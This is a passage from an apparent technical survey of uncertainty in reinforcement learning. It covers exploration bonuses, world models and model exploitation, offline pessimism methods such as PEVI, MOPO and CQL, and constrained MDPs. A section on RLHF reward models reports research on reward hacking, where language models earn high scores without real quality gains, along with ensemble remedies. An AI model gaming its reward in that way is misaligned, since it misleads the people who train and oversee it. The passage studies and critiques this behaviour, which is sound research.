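| Robot | Constant noise | ADEU with RND | ADEU with value spread | RND as a bonus | Value spread as optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 564 | 745 | 413 | 1 | 355 |
| Hopper | 376 | 733 | 293 | 10 | 245 |
| Swimmer | 40 | 52 | 36 | −3 | 32 |
| Ant | 345 | 1,072 | 1,134 | −2,658 | 585 |
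| Humanoid | 86 | 313 | 512 | 85 | 89 |
| Humanoid Standup | 61,511 | 73,895 | 72,978 | 55,211 | 54,928 |

The RND signal failed as a bonus, but when ADEU used it to control the noise, results were better than with constant noise on all six robots. ADEU with RND also beat Noisy Nets, which explores by perturbing the network's weights, on every robot. When ADEU used value spread instead, it did worse than constant noise on three of the robots.

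However, some of the gain in this comparison may come simply from less noise. ADEU multiplies TD3's noise setting of 0.2 by a factor between 0.5 and 1 for any positive uncertainty, so its own setting is always between 0.1 and 0.2. A test with constant noise at a lower setting would separate the effect of less noise from the effect of adapting noise to uncertainty. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis also report that a version of ADEU solved DeepSea on grids up to about 80 × 80, while ensembles of DQNs struggled above 60 × 60. That version copies an earlier method that keeps exploring for a random number of steps, so the result is weak evidence about uncertainty estimates.

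Diaz-Bone and colleagues combined their cosine waves and separate networks in an algorithm called DEVOTE. They compared it with RND, Thompson sampling using an ensemble with random priors, a method based on a learned world model, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which explores only through random variation in its actions. In three environments without rewards, they measured how much of the state space each agent reached. DEVOTE matched the best alternative on a 50 × 50 DeepSea grid and outperformed them all in a spiral maze and with a running robot. RND improved on SAC in DeepSea and with the running robot but failed in the maze, while Thompson sampling did well only in the maze.

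In two other tasks, an easy reward taught the agent a useful skill but did not lead it to the goal. A four-legged robot had to go around a wall, and a robot arm had to carry a cube to a raised target. DEVOTE had the highest return in both after 40 million steps. RND was the only other method that solved the first task, but it explored less than SAC in the second.

DEVOTE adds up the sizes of the leftover errors along a path, which is closer to adding standard deviations than variances. It therefore gives a looser estimate of uncertainty than the uncertainty Bellman equation, which adds variances. Adding up sizes still improved exploration in the maze and with the running robot, where being too optimistic could not lose any reward.

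DEVOTE also needed periodic partial resets of the networks that drive exploration. Without them, the agent in a U-shaped maze stayed in the part it already knew because its networks could no longer follow a changing bonus. The best length scale was 1 in the spiral maze and 7.5 for the running robot. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose it for each environment through preliminary exploration tests. An agent that has to explore efficiently the first time cannot run such tests.

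## Exploring and planning with an uncertain world model

A world model is a learned predictor of next states and rewards that lets an agent test plans without taking real steps. The agent repeatedly acts in the environment, records the results, fits the model to its records, and uses the model to improve its behaviour. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) describes several ways to use the model for this improvement. Some agents plan afresh before every action, while "Dyna-style" agents train a model-free learner on simulated experience.

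The loop saves samples because the agent can learn about many policies from one real step. Once a robot has learned how its wheels respond, it can simulate routes it has never driven and predict their outcomes using only computation.

However, each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so errors compound. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 1 cm and enlarges the existing error by 10%. The total is about 6 cm after 5 steps and more than 11 metres after 50.

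Planning amplifies the effect of model errors because the planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted return, which is often one whose return the model overestimates. If 1,000 plans are all worth 0 and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan has a predicted return of about 3.2 on average. With ten plans, the average is about 1.5, so searching more plans widens the gap between predicted and actual return. This is model exploitation, in which a policy scores well in a learned model by using the model's errors. Acting on the plan gives the agent data that correct the error, but the planner may then find another error, and each correction takes real steps.

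### PILCO, PETS and MBPO

Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen's PILCO (2011) models the environment with a Gaussian process. It predicts a normal distribution over the next state, passes that distribution through the model at each later step, and searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The distribution includes the model's uncertainty, so a policy that works under only one guess about the environment has a low expected return. PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from about 20 seconds of experience.

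Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced PETS in 2018. It uses an ensemble of neural networks instead, which scales to more complex robots. Each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and the spread represents aleatoric uncertainty. PETS simulates many action sequences under different networks and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average return. Chua and colleagues reported that on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than soft actor-critic and 125 times fewer than proximal policy optimisation, another model-free method.

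In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) point out that PILCO and one version of PETS draw a new model at every simulated step to save computation. This treats a lasting error as independent noise at each step. In the earlier example of a robot that is wrong about the size of its wheels, such a simulation would give the position error a standard deviation of 10 cm after 100 steps instead of the true 100 cm. Another version of PETS avoids this by keeping the same network for a whole simulated episode.

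Michael Janner and colleagues' MBPO (2019) also uses an ensemble, but its main protection against model error is to keep the model's simulations short. It starts them from states the agent has visited in the environment, runs them for a few steps, and trains soft actor-critic on the results. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 environment steps as soft actor-critic did after 3 million.

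### Stopping where the model is unreliable

Short simulations can make an agent short-sighted. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore look for a way to run long ones safely. They start from the inequality

true return ≥ predicted return − C,

where C limits how much the model can overstate a policy's return. C grows with the length of the simulation and with the largest mismatch between model and environment in the region where the agent uses the model. The agent can therefore keep C small by staying in regions where the model is accurate, even if its simulations are long. It cannot measure the mismatch directly, so it uses ensemble disagreement as a substitute and ends a simulation when disagreement passes a threshold.

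Small errors can still add up inside the accurate region. The group's Infoprop method treats the networks' predictions as noisy measurements of one true distribution. Suppose every network predicts noise with a variance of 1, and the networks' means vary around a combined estimate with a variance of 0.25. Drawing a network at random at each step gives the simulated next state a variance of 1.25, which overstates the randomness of the environment. Infoprop multiplies each draw's distance from the combined estimate by 1/1.25, or 0.8, and adds new noise with a variance of 0.2. The resulting variance is 0.64 × 1.25 + 0.2 = 1, the variance of the real noise alone. The added noise reflects the agent's uncertainty about which real state the draw corresponds to. Infoprop keeps a running total of the information lost this way and ends the simulation when the total is too high.

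Frauenknecht and colleagues report that a small one-wheeled robot trained with this method learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving, and substantially outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a model. The simulations reduced the amount of real driving needed, but they required a great deal of computation and ran on a computing cluster. The method assumes that the networks' errors are not all in the same direction. If every network makes the same mistake, their predictions match and the simulation continues despite the error.

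### Letting the planner choose the error

These methods average over plausible models, or avoid places where the models disagree, and then choose the plan with the best expected return, so none of them sends the agent towards what it doesn't know.

Suppose an agent has five equally plausible models, and a difficult manoeuvre earns a reward of 10 in one of them and nothing in the others. Running the motors reduces the reward by 1. The average return is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so an agent that maximises the average tries the manoeuvre and learns whether it works. If running the motors reduces the reward by 3, the average is −1. The agent stays still, collects no useful data, and makes the same choice in the next episode. An optimistic agent would plan using the best case, a return of 10 − 3 = 7, and still try the manoeuvre.

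UCRL2 is optimistic in this way, but it has to search for the best policy and the best plausible model together, which is generally intractable when states and actions are continuous. Curi and colleagues turn this search into ordinary planning with an algorithm called H-UCRL, where the H stands for "hallucinated". If μ(s, a) is the model's average prediction and σ(s, a) its epistemic uncertainty, the planner works with

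next state = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η + noise, with η between −1 and 1.

The multiplier β sets the width of the range, as in the earlier definition of a calibrated set of models. The planner chooses both the action a and the error η, treating η as an extra control input that it can use without a penalty. With μ = 1 metre, σ = 0.1 metres and β = 2, it can set a cart's predicted position anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 metres. Each component of the state has its own η, so for a robot with 6 motors and 17 state components, the planner chooses 23 numbers per step.

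Any method that can plan with a known model can solve this enlarged problem. The agent then carries out only the real actions. If the imagined help was unrealistic, the attempt fails, but the data it produces reduce σ in the states the agent visited. As σ shrinks, the imaginary motors weaken and H-UCRL turns into planning with the average model.

Curi and colleagues tested H-UCRL on simulated robots, with a reward for being in a good state minus ρ times a penalty for using the motors. One task was to swing up a pendulum, with no reward for its state until it was near the top. With ρ = 0, every method succeeded, because random movement was enough to discover how to swing it up. At ρ = 0.1, averaging over models succeeded only some of the time. At ρ = 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded, with both Gaussian processes and ensembles.

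The advantage depended on the task. When a robot arm had to reach or push something and its reward changed smoothly with distance to the goal, all the methods did equally well after 50 episodes. When the arm received a reward only near the goal, H-UCRL did better, especially if using the motors was penalized. H-UCRL also learned faster on HalfCheetah at every value of ρ, including zero. Optimism therefore helped most when rewards were sparse or movement was penalized, though the HalfCheetah result shows it can also help with complicated movements.

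Thompson sampling did worse than H-UCRL, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that optimism about every state at once is excessive. H-UCRL has this kind of optimism because it can choose a favourable error at every step. Curi and colleagues suggest that the ensemble explains the result. Thompson sampling follows one of only five networks for a whole episode, and each network's errors may be favourable on one part of the route and unfavourable on another. H-UCRL uses the spread of all five at each step. The experiments are therefore better evidence about sampling from a small ensemble than about sampling from a good posterior.

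The algorithm also has a regret bound. For Gaussian processes with a common kernel, regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. But the bound contains a factor raised to the power of the episode's length. If that factor is 2 and an episode has 50 steps, the result is about 10¹⁵, which is too large to help predict how many episodes the agent will need. For neural networks, the proof also requires a kind of calibrated bound that recalibration doesn't guarantee.

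### Exploring for information

An agent can also ignore reward at first and explore to improve its model. Plan2Explore, which Ramanan Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains an ensemble to predict the next state and plans routes to states where the predictions disagree. Because it searches in simulation, it can head for informative states it hasn't visited. It can later use the model to learn tasks it didn't know about while exploring.

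Disagreement stands in for the information an observation would give about the dynamics. For a single normally distributed quantity, with epistemic variance σ² and noise variance v, the expected information gain is

½ ln(1 + σ²/v).

With σ² = 1 and v = 1, the gain is 0.35 nats. If the noise variance v is 100 instead, the gain falls to 0.005, because one result provides little information. The gain is also 0.005 if v is 1 but earlier data have reduced σ² to 0.01. An agent that maximised the gain would soon stop watching the television showing static.

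However, it might spend a long time learning about things that don't affect its task. Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues have proposed two methods that combine information with reward. MaxInfoRL (2024) adds an information bonus to standard model-free algorithms and adjusts its weight during training. SOMBRL (2025) plans with a learned model to maximise a weighted sum of reward and epistemic uncertainty. It needs no imaginary motors, so planning is simpler than in H-UCRL, but the agent's behaviour depends on the weight. In the example with five models and motors that cost 3, the agent tries the manoeuvre only if the weighted uncertainty exceeds 1.

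Another approach is to measure only the uncertainty that could change the agent's decision. *How Hard Is It to Confuse a World Model?* (Radji and Maillard, 2025) searches for the model closest to the learned one in which a policy that is inferior under the learned model beats the best one. Closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence along the best policy's path, much as the Lai–Robbins bound compares two bandit arms. If the divergence is small, the agent would learn little about which model is right by following the best policy. In a small maze, the search found a model in which the agent could take a shortcut through a wall, while most of the maze behaved as before.

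The search took 165 iterations after the network had trained for 100 passes over its data, and 1,506 after 500 passes. Radji and Maillard take this as a sign that their measure tracks the model's uncertainty. But both networks trained on the same 50,000 transitions, so the experiment varied how well the network fitted the data, not how much data it had. Radji and Maillard leave open how to turn the measure into an exploration method.

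### When imagined states drift back to familiar ones

An agent that sees through a camera usually has a latent world model, which compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code. Dreamer, a widely used family of agents, trains its policy on imagined sequences of these codes. Designers have generally assumed that ensemble disagreement works as well for codes as for measured positions and speeds.

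Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested this assumption on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, hopping, and running with two robots, one of them cheetah-like. They trained Dreamer-style models five times on each task, for a million steps each time, and measured uncertainty with an ensemble of five networks. They also added a decoder that translates the codes into body positions, so they could run the same actions in the real simulator and compare the positions at each of 50 steps.

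For each trained model, the researchers picked ten familiar starting states, where disagreement was lowest, and ten unfamiliar ones, where it was highest. Disagreement distinguished the two groups at the start but did not track later errors. The error in body position grew in both groups, while disagreement stayed low from familiar states and quickly fell to the same low level from unfamiliar ones. Some fall was to be expected because the unfamiliar states were selected for high disagreement, but selection cannot explain why disagreement stayed low as the errors grew.

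The reason appears to be that the model pulls imagined sequences towards familiar situations. Suppose a walking robot trips, but the model's next few codes drift back to ordinary walking. All five networks predict ordinary steps well, so their predictions are similar, even though the real robot is on the floor. Their disagreement measures uncertainty about what follows the imagined state, but not about whether the robot would be in that state. Berger and colleagues found such drift in two-dimensional plots of the codes, though they present the plots as observations, not proof. A model of measured positions became unstable instead of drifting this way, and its uncertainty was high, but they tested it on a different version of the cheetah task.

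The models also overestimated rewards during imagined sequences, although their reward predictions were accurate when they received each new image and predicted only one step ahead. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar states often had high rewards, because a trained agent usually performs well. Ordinary model exploitation may also contribute, since Dreamer's policy learns from the model's predictions.

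This weakens the protections described above. Infoprop's running total would still include the high uncertainty at an unfamiliar start, but a total based on disagreement would miss most of the error that builds up afterwards. An exploring agent might also underrate distant places if its imagined route there drifts back to somewhere familiar. Berger and colleagues didn't test either case.

### Carrying doubt forward

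Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, propose a way to keep earlier doubt from disappearing. Their method, LucidWM, applies to models whose codes consist of categorical variables. A standard model turns its outputs into probabilities for the next code. LucidWM treats them as amounts of evidence and, with its usual setting, computes

doubt = 2 / (2 + total evidence).

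If evidence were a simple count, a transition the agent had tried eight times would have a doubt of 0.2, and an untried one a doubt of 1. In a neural network, the ordinary training loss doesn't determine the total evidence, so LucidWM adds a penalty that lowers the total wherever the data don't support it. The proof that this works treats every state and action separately, so it doesn't cover networks that generalise between them. For those networks, the support comes from experiments.

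The method converts the doubt at each step into a trust value and multiplies these values along the imagined sequence. If two steps each have a doubt of 0.40, trust falls to 0.61 after the first and 0.37 after the second, and it stays there even if all the later steps look familiar. When trust is low, the agent relies less on the rest of the imagined sequence and more on its learned value estimate for the state it has reached.

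The table compares LucidWM with disagreement among five transition predictors on four kinds of world model. The detection score measures how well a method distinguishes images of a newly opened room from familiar ones, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The other columns show how many times higher each method's reading was when random actions replaced the robot's real ones in the cheetah task.

| World model | Detection score, LucidWM | Detection score, disagreement | Response to random actions, LucidWM | Response to random actions, disagreement |
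|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.04 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.33 | 2.76 | 1.04 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.83 | 3.67 | 1.72 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.59 | 4.30 | 2.18 |

On two of the models, disagreement made the new room look more familiar than the rest of the maze. In a separate test on the cheetah task, dropping the 20% of imagined steps with the least accumulated trust removed 32% of the prediction error, while choosing steps only by their individual uncertainty removed 19%. Much of that benefit arises because later steps are less accurate. In tests on three tasks, dropping the latest steps worked about as well. But among steps at the same depth, dropping those with the least trust still removed up to 23% of the error.

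The gains in behaviour are less certain. In one maze run, an agent that turned back when its uncertainty stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. In Crafter, a survival game, choosing plans by how reliable they seemed reduced deaths only slightly, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps.

LucidWM also leaves the faulty predictions in place. The LucidWM paper proves that trust affects how quickly the value estimates converge, but that they still converge to the policy's value in the learned model. If the model overstates that value, as in Berger and colleagues' tests, training long enough on the same model would reproduce the overestimate. The LucidWM experiments do not repeat the 50-step comparison with true body positions, and the agents trained on imagined sequences of only 15 or 16 steps. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates will not be enough and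 that the latent models themselves have to change.

### Looking for what the camera cannot see

A latent model can also be wrong because the important part of the scene is out of view. A robot told to go to the fridge may have learned that fridges are usually on the right, and a model that predicts a single future will predict one there. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that generates several possible futures for each plan. The planner prefers plans whose predicted futures are close to the goal, and adds a bonus for plans whose futures vary.

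In a simulated kitchen, a model that predicted a single future reached the goal in 45% of 60 trials. Generating several futures raised this to 72%, and adding the bonus raised it to 80%. In a breakdown of 39 trials, the bonus raised successes from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6 when less than half of the goal was visible at the start, but lowered them from 21 in 22 to 19 in 22 when the goal was almost fully visible. These samples are small, but the results fit the idea that an agent should stop seeking information once it can see where to go. The bonus had the same weight in both cases, and Feng and colleagues leave automatic adjustment to future work.

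The variation among these futures differs from ensemble disagreement. It reflects what the robot cannot currently see, which turning its head may reveal, and does not show whether the model has had enough training data. It also includes true randomness, so a television showing static in the kitchen could earn the same bonus as a hidden fridge.

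## Pessimism: learning from data that cannot be added to

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed data set, such as hospital records of past treatments or carmakers' recordings of human driving, and can't try anything itself. Researchers call the policy that produced the data the behaviour policy. An exploration bonus is useless here because the agent can't collect new data. Many offline methods therefore subtract the same kind of quantity that an exploring agent would add as a bonus.

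### Why the sign flips

For example, a data set might contain two actions with rewards between 0 and 1. Action A averaged 0.7 over 1,000 trials, and action B averaged 0.9 over 2 trials. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, the average of n trials exceeds the true mean by √(ln 20 / 2n) or more with probability at most 5%. Subtracting this margin gives a lower confidence bound of 0.66 for A and 0.03 for B, so a pessimistic agent picks A. Adding it gives an upper bound of 0.74 for A and 1.77 for B, so an optimistic agent picks B.

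When an agent can keep learning, trying B is sensible, because a few more trials will show whether the 0.9 was luck. Offline, the agent can't collect more data to correct an overestimate, and if it picks the highest estimate, it tends to pick an overestimate. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this spurious correlation, because the same data determine both the agent's choice and the errors in its estimates.

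Uneven data make the problem worse. Suppose 99 actions are worth 0 and have 100 trials each, while one more action is worth −1 and has a single trial. If the noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the 99 averages will be about 0.25. The bad action's single result exceeds that about 11% of the time, and the agent then chooses the worst action permanently. Subtracting 2/√n from each average, which is twice its typical error after n trials, cuts the probability of this mistake to about 0.1%.

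### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang extend this idea to tasks with many steps in an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). It starts at the last step of the episode and works backwards. For each state and action, it computes

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated average value of the next state − Γ(s, a),

and keeps the result between 0 and the number of steps left. The policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state, and that Q becomes the state's value when the algorithm plans the step before. Value iteration therefore carries doubt backwards. A familiar corridor gets a low value if it leads only to unfamiliar rooms.

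With high probability, the penalty Γ has to be at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step simultaneously. In a linear MDP, the bonus from LSVI-UCB meets this condition, so PEVI can use the same formula with a minus sign.

When the condition holds, the loss compared with the best policy π\* is at most

2 × Σ E_π\*[Γ(s, a)],

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode and the average is over the states and actions that π\* would visit. The reason is that the penalty covers every error, so the computed value never exceeds what the agent's policy will really earn. Along the best policy's path, the computed value can be too low by at most 2Γ per step, with up to Γ from the estimation error and Γ from the penalty. The agent chooses the highest computed values, so it earns at least the best policy's value minus this shortfall.

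The bound depends only on how well the data cover the best policy's path. In a bandit with 100 actions, with 95% confidence that all the confidence bounds hold at once, an action tried 1,000 times has a margin of 0.064. If that action is the best, the agent loses at most 0.13, however few times the other 99 were tried. If the best action was tried only twice, its margin is 1.44, and the bound on the loss is too large to guarantee anything.

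Earlier theory usually required data on everything a policy might do. For PEVI, recordings of competent driving can be enough, even without examples of bad driving. The data may also come from a changing mixture of policies, as long as it all comes from the same environment. Jin, Yang and Wang proved that, for linear MDPs, no algorithm can improve on PEVI's guarantee by more than factors of the number of features and the horizon. For tabular MDPs, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a variant of PEVI whose penalty depends on the variance of the next state's value, like the bonus in the second version of UCBVI. This variant needs close to the fewest samples possible.

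### Penalising or stopping a learned model

No penalty provably covers every error a neural network can make, so deep offline methods use substitutes without that guarantee. Two methods from 2020 apply pessimism to a learned world model, where the main danger is that the policy will exploit the model's errors.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the policy on simulated steps with the reward

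r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u is an estimate of the model's error. If u is never too small, the policy's true return is at least its penalised return in the model. It is also within 2λ times the total expected u along any other policy's simulated path of that policy's true return. The agent may therefore leave the data when the expected gain outweighs the penalty.

In the proof, λ is very large. It is 99 when γ = 0.99 and rewards are at most 1, so the agent loses nearly a full step's reward wherever the predicted probabilities may be off by 0.01 in total. Yu and colleagues instead tune λ. For u they use the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts for the next state, and they acknowledge that this choice has no guarantee. It is a questionable measure of epistemic uncertainty because each network's predicted standard deviation represents noise. The penalty can stay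 high where outcomes are noisy but the data are plentiful, and it can be low where there are no data, since all the networks may predict little noise there.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharp boundary instead, dividing state-action pairs into known ones, where the model's error is below a limit, and unknown ones. Any unknown pair in the model leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a large negative reward. R-MAX does the opposite by treating whatever the agent does not know as the best place in the environment.

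With enough data, the loss under MOReL is at most 2R/(1 − γ) times the average of γᵀ, where R is the largest possible reward and T is the time at which the best policy first takes an unknown step. For γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1.3R if that step comes after 500 steps and 181R if it comes after 10. Returns can differ by at most 200R, so the second bound is almost useless. MOPO's softer penalty lets the agent pass briefly through uncertain states and return to known ones, which MOReL forbids.

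### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs neither a world model nor an explicit estimate of uncertainty. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that uncertainty estimates borrowed from exploration had generally performed poorly offline, where they need to be much more accurate. CQL trains Q(s, a) in the ordinary way but adds this term to the loss:

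α × (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the actions in the data).

Minimising the loss lowers the values of actions that the policy favours and the data rarely contain. In a table, the result is

Q(s, a) = ordinary target − α × (π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) − 1),

where π is the policy and π_b is the behaviour policy. Suppose the policy chooses two actions equally often, the data contain them 90% and 10% of the time, and α is 0.1. The common action's value rises by 0.04 and the rare action's falls by 0.40, so the policy's average value falls by 0.18. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for large enough α, the policy's average value is a lower bound on the true one, even though single actions may have values that are too high.

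The penalty depends on proportions, not the number of trials. The rare action loses 0.40 whether it has 10 trials out of 100 or 100,000 out of a million, even though 100,000 trials leave little doubt about its value. Kumar and colleagues point out that the α needed for the guarantee shrinks as data accumulate, but the designer has to lower it.

### Results on recorded data

D4RL is a collection of recorded data for simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy. "Mixed" data contain everything a learner experienced until it reached a certain level of skill, and "medium-expert" data combine data from a fully trained policy and a weaker one. The table compares imitation of the data, MBPO without a penalty, MOPO and CQL, using scores from Yu et al. and Kumar et al.

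| Data | Robot | Imitation | MBPO | MOPO | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 36.1 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Medium | Hopper | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 |
| Mixed | HalfCheetah | 38.4 | 47.3 | 53.1 | 46.2 |
| Mixed | Hopper | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 48.6 |
| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 111.0 |

MOPO did best on the varied "mixed" data, where a model has more to learn from. On the last row it scored far below simple imitation, and its penalty made it worse than MBPO. CQL was more consistent. Its largest advantage came when the data combined very good and very bad behaviour. On Hopper with random and expert data, it scored 110.5, against 11.1 for the best earlier method. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's score on such mixtures fell as the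 share of random data rose. MOReL had the best results in 12 of the 20 settings that Kidambi and colleagues tested, while the best earlier method led in 5.

A learned model also lets an agent do things that nobody recorded. Yu and colleagues took data from a cheetah-like robot learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded episode had a return of 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO reached 4,017. MBPO, which has no penalty, reached 2,971, so most of the gain came from the model and the rest from the penalty. When a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, MBPO reached only 14, while MOPO reached 2,531.

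These scores are now dated, but later work still builds on the same ideas. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with proximal policy optimisation to train real robots from recorded data. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a new kind of world model and stops simulations when they reach a region where the model is unreliable. The paper shows that this is equivalent to planning with a version of MOReL's HALT state.

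### Reward models for language models

Language models are often trained on a learned reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred ones higher scores. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well, with a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. If no new comparisons can be added, nothing corrects the reward model when it overrates some kind of response.

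*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that a reward model can fit its data well and still fail as a target, because training leads the language model to responses unlike those in the data. Typical results are repetitive, wordy or exaggerated answers that score well but people dislike. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues compared a reward model's scores with those of a stronger "gold" model that stood in for human judgement, and found that the two sets of scores diverged as training continued.

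One remedy is to train several reward models and score each response pessimistically. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes three scoring rules that Thomas Coste and colleagues tested in 2023: the mean of the scores, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without a real gain in quality. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that the reduction could be substantial, particularly when the preference labels were noisy.

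Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula,

pessimistic reward = −β ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the ensemble's scores r. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6. The formula gives 0.18 for β = 1 and −0.84 for β = 0.1. The variance rule gives 0.24 and −2.96, and the last figure is far below the score of even the harshest member. Hahami and colleagues offer the variance rule as a default for small ensembles all the same, but they did not test it in experiments.

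No such rule can detect an error that all the members share. Suppose each reward model's error is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.5. Estimated from the spread among five models, the error would be about 0.5, but the actual error of their average would be about 1.02. Adding more models would barely reduce the actual error.

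Real ensembles have this weakness. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, but that their members can fail in the same way. According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein's group also reported that using the lowest score can work worse than using the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that disagreement among language reward models was only weakly related to their errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports that Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to fine-tuning every member from the same language model.

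Another approach measures how unusual a response is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose features inside the reward model are far from those of the fine-tuned model's responses. It scales the distance by how much the features normally vary in each direction, so the penalty resembles the linear-MDP formula. This needs only one reward model, and the penalty can be high even where an ensemble would agree. But it can't detect errors about familiar responses, such as a preference for long answers that is already present in the human comparisons.

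### What a pessimistic agent never learns

Pessimism can lose a great deal of reward if the data rarely contain the best action, as when doctors mostly prescribed the worse of two drugs. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) points out that optimism may then do better even offline, because the good action is also the uncertain one. The agent usually can't tell from the data whether an action is rare because it is bad, so the reason to use pessimism is its guarantee, not better results on every data set.

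If an agent stays pessimistic after it starts acting, the loss becomes permanent. In the example with A and B, 25 more trials of B averaging 0.9 would raise B's lower bound above A's. The agent never makes any of those trials, because more trials of A only raise A's lower bound toward 0.7. If B's true mean is 0.9, the agent loses 0.2 a round, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. It learns nothing more about B until another source supplies the data, such as a mentor who demonstrates the action.

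### From offline to online learning

The simplest solution is to turn the penalty back into a bonus once the agent can act. The offline data still help, because they keep the bonus small for familiar actions. If B's true mean is only 0.5, an optimistic agent with the same margins stops choosing it after about 30 trials and loses about 6 in reward. That loss is worth risking for a possible gain of 0.2 a round, provided that a bad trial does no harm beyond the lost reward. For a robot that might fall, the sudden change of sign is dangerous, because it leads the agent immediately to the actions with the least data.

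A more gradual method keeps the penalty and lets new data shrink it. In Frauenknecht and colleagues' work with a one-wheeled robot, the region where they trust the model similarly tends to grow as the robot collects data. This growth depends on real runs that reach the edge of the region, so a policy that always stays well inside it would learn little about what lies beyond.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that a cautious start makes a language model's later learning less safe, contrary to what designers usually assume. They trained a model on pairs of higher-rated and lower-rated responses at three levels of conservatism, which is how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour. Each version then learned from the average score of three reward models, while the researchers measured its true accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their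 measure of cumulative reward hacking was 31 for the least conservative version, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most conservative.

The evidence for this claim is weak. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six, so they can't support the statistical significance that Sahoo and colleagues report. Their explanation is that conservative training makes responses less varied, but the three models' outputs were almost equally random before online learning. The conservatism setting also determined the strength of a penalty during online learning, so the experiment changed offline training and online learning at once. A fair test would keep the online penalty fixed while varying the offline training, and repeat each setting several times.

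## Safe exploration: optimistic about reward, pessimistic about harm

A robot that might find a shortcut but might also fall down the stairs needs both an exploration bonus and a pessimistic penalty. It can have both if it estimates reward and harm separately. Uncertainty then raises its estimate of the reward, which encourages it to explore, and its estimate of the harm, which discourages risky actions.

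### A budget for harm

A constrained MDP (CMDP) is an MDP in which every step has a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 when a robot hits something and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward in an episode, J_c(π) is the expected total cost, and d is a budget that the designer sets. If each collision costs 1 and d is 0.01, a policy within the budget has a collision in at most one episode in a hundred on average.

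A designer could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, but then a large enough reward would justify any amount of harm. A budget prevents this, but it limits only the average harm. Suppose a fast route has a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 2, a slow route has a reward of 4 and no cost, and the budget d is 1. The best policy picks each route with probability 1/2, for an average reward of 7 and an average cost of 1. Each fast trip still has an expected cost of twice the budget. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) point out in *DOPE* that the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random in this way, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP.

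### Meeting the budget while learning

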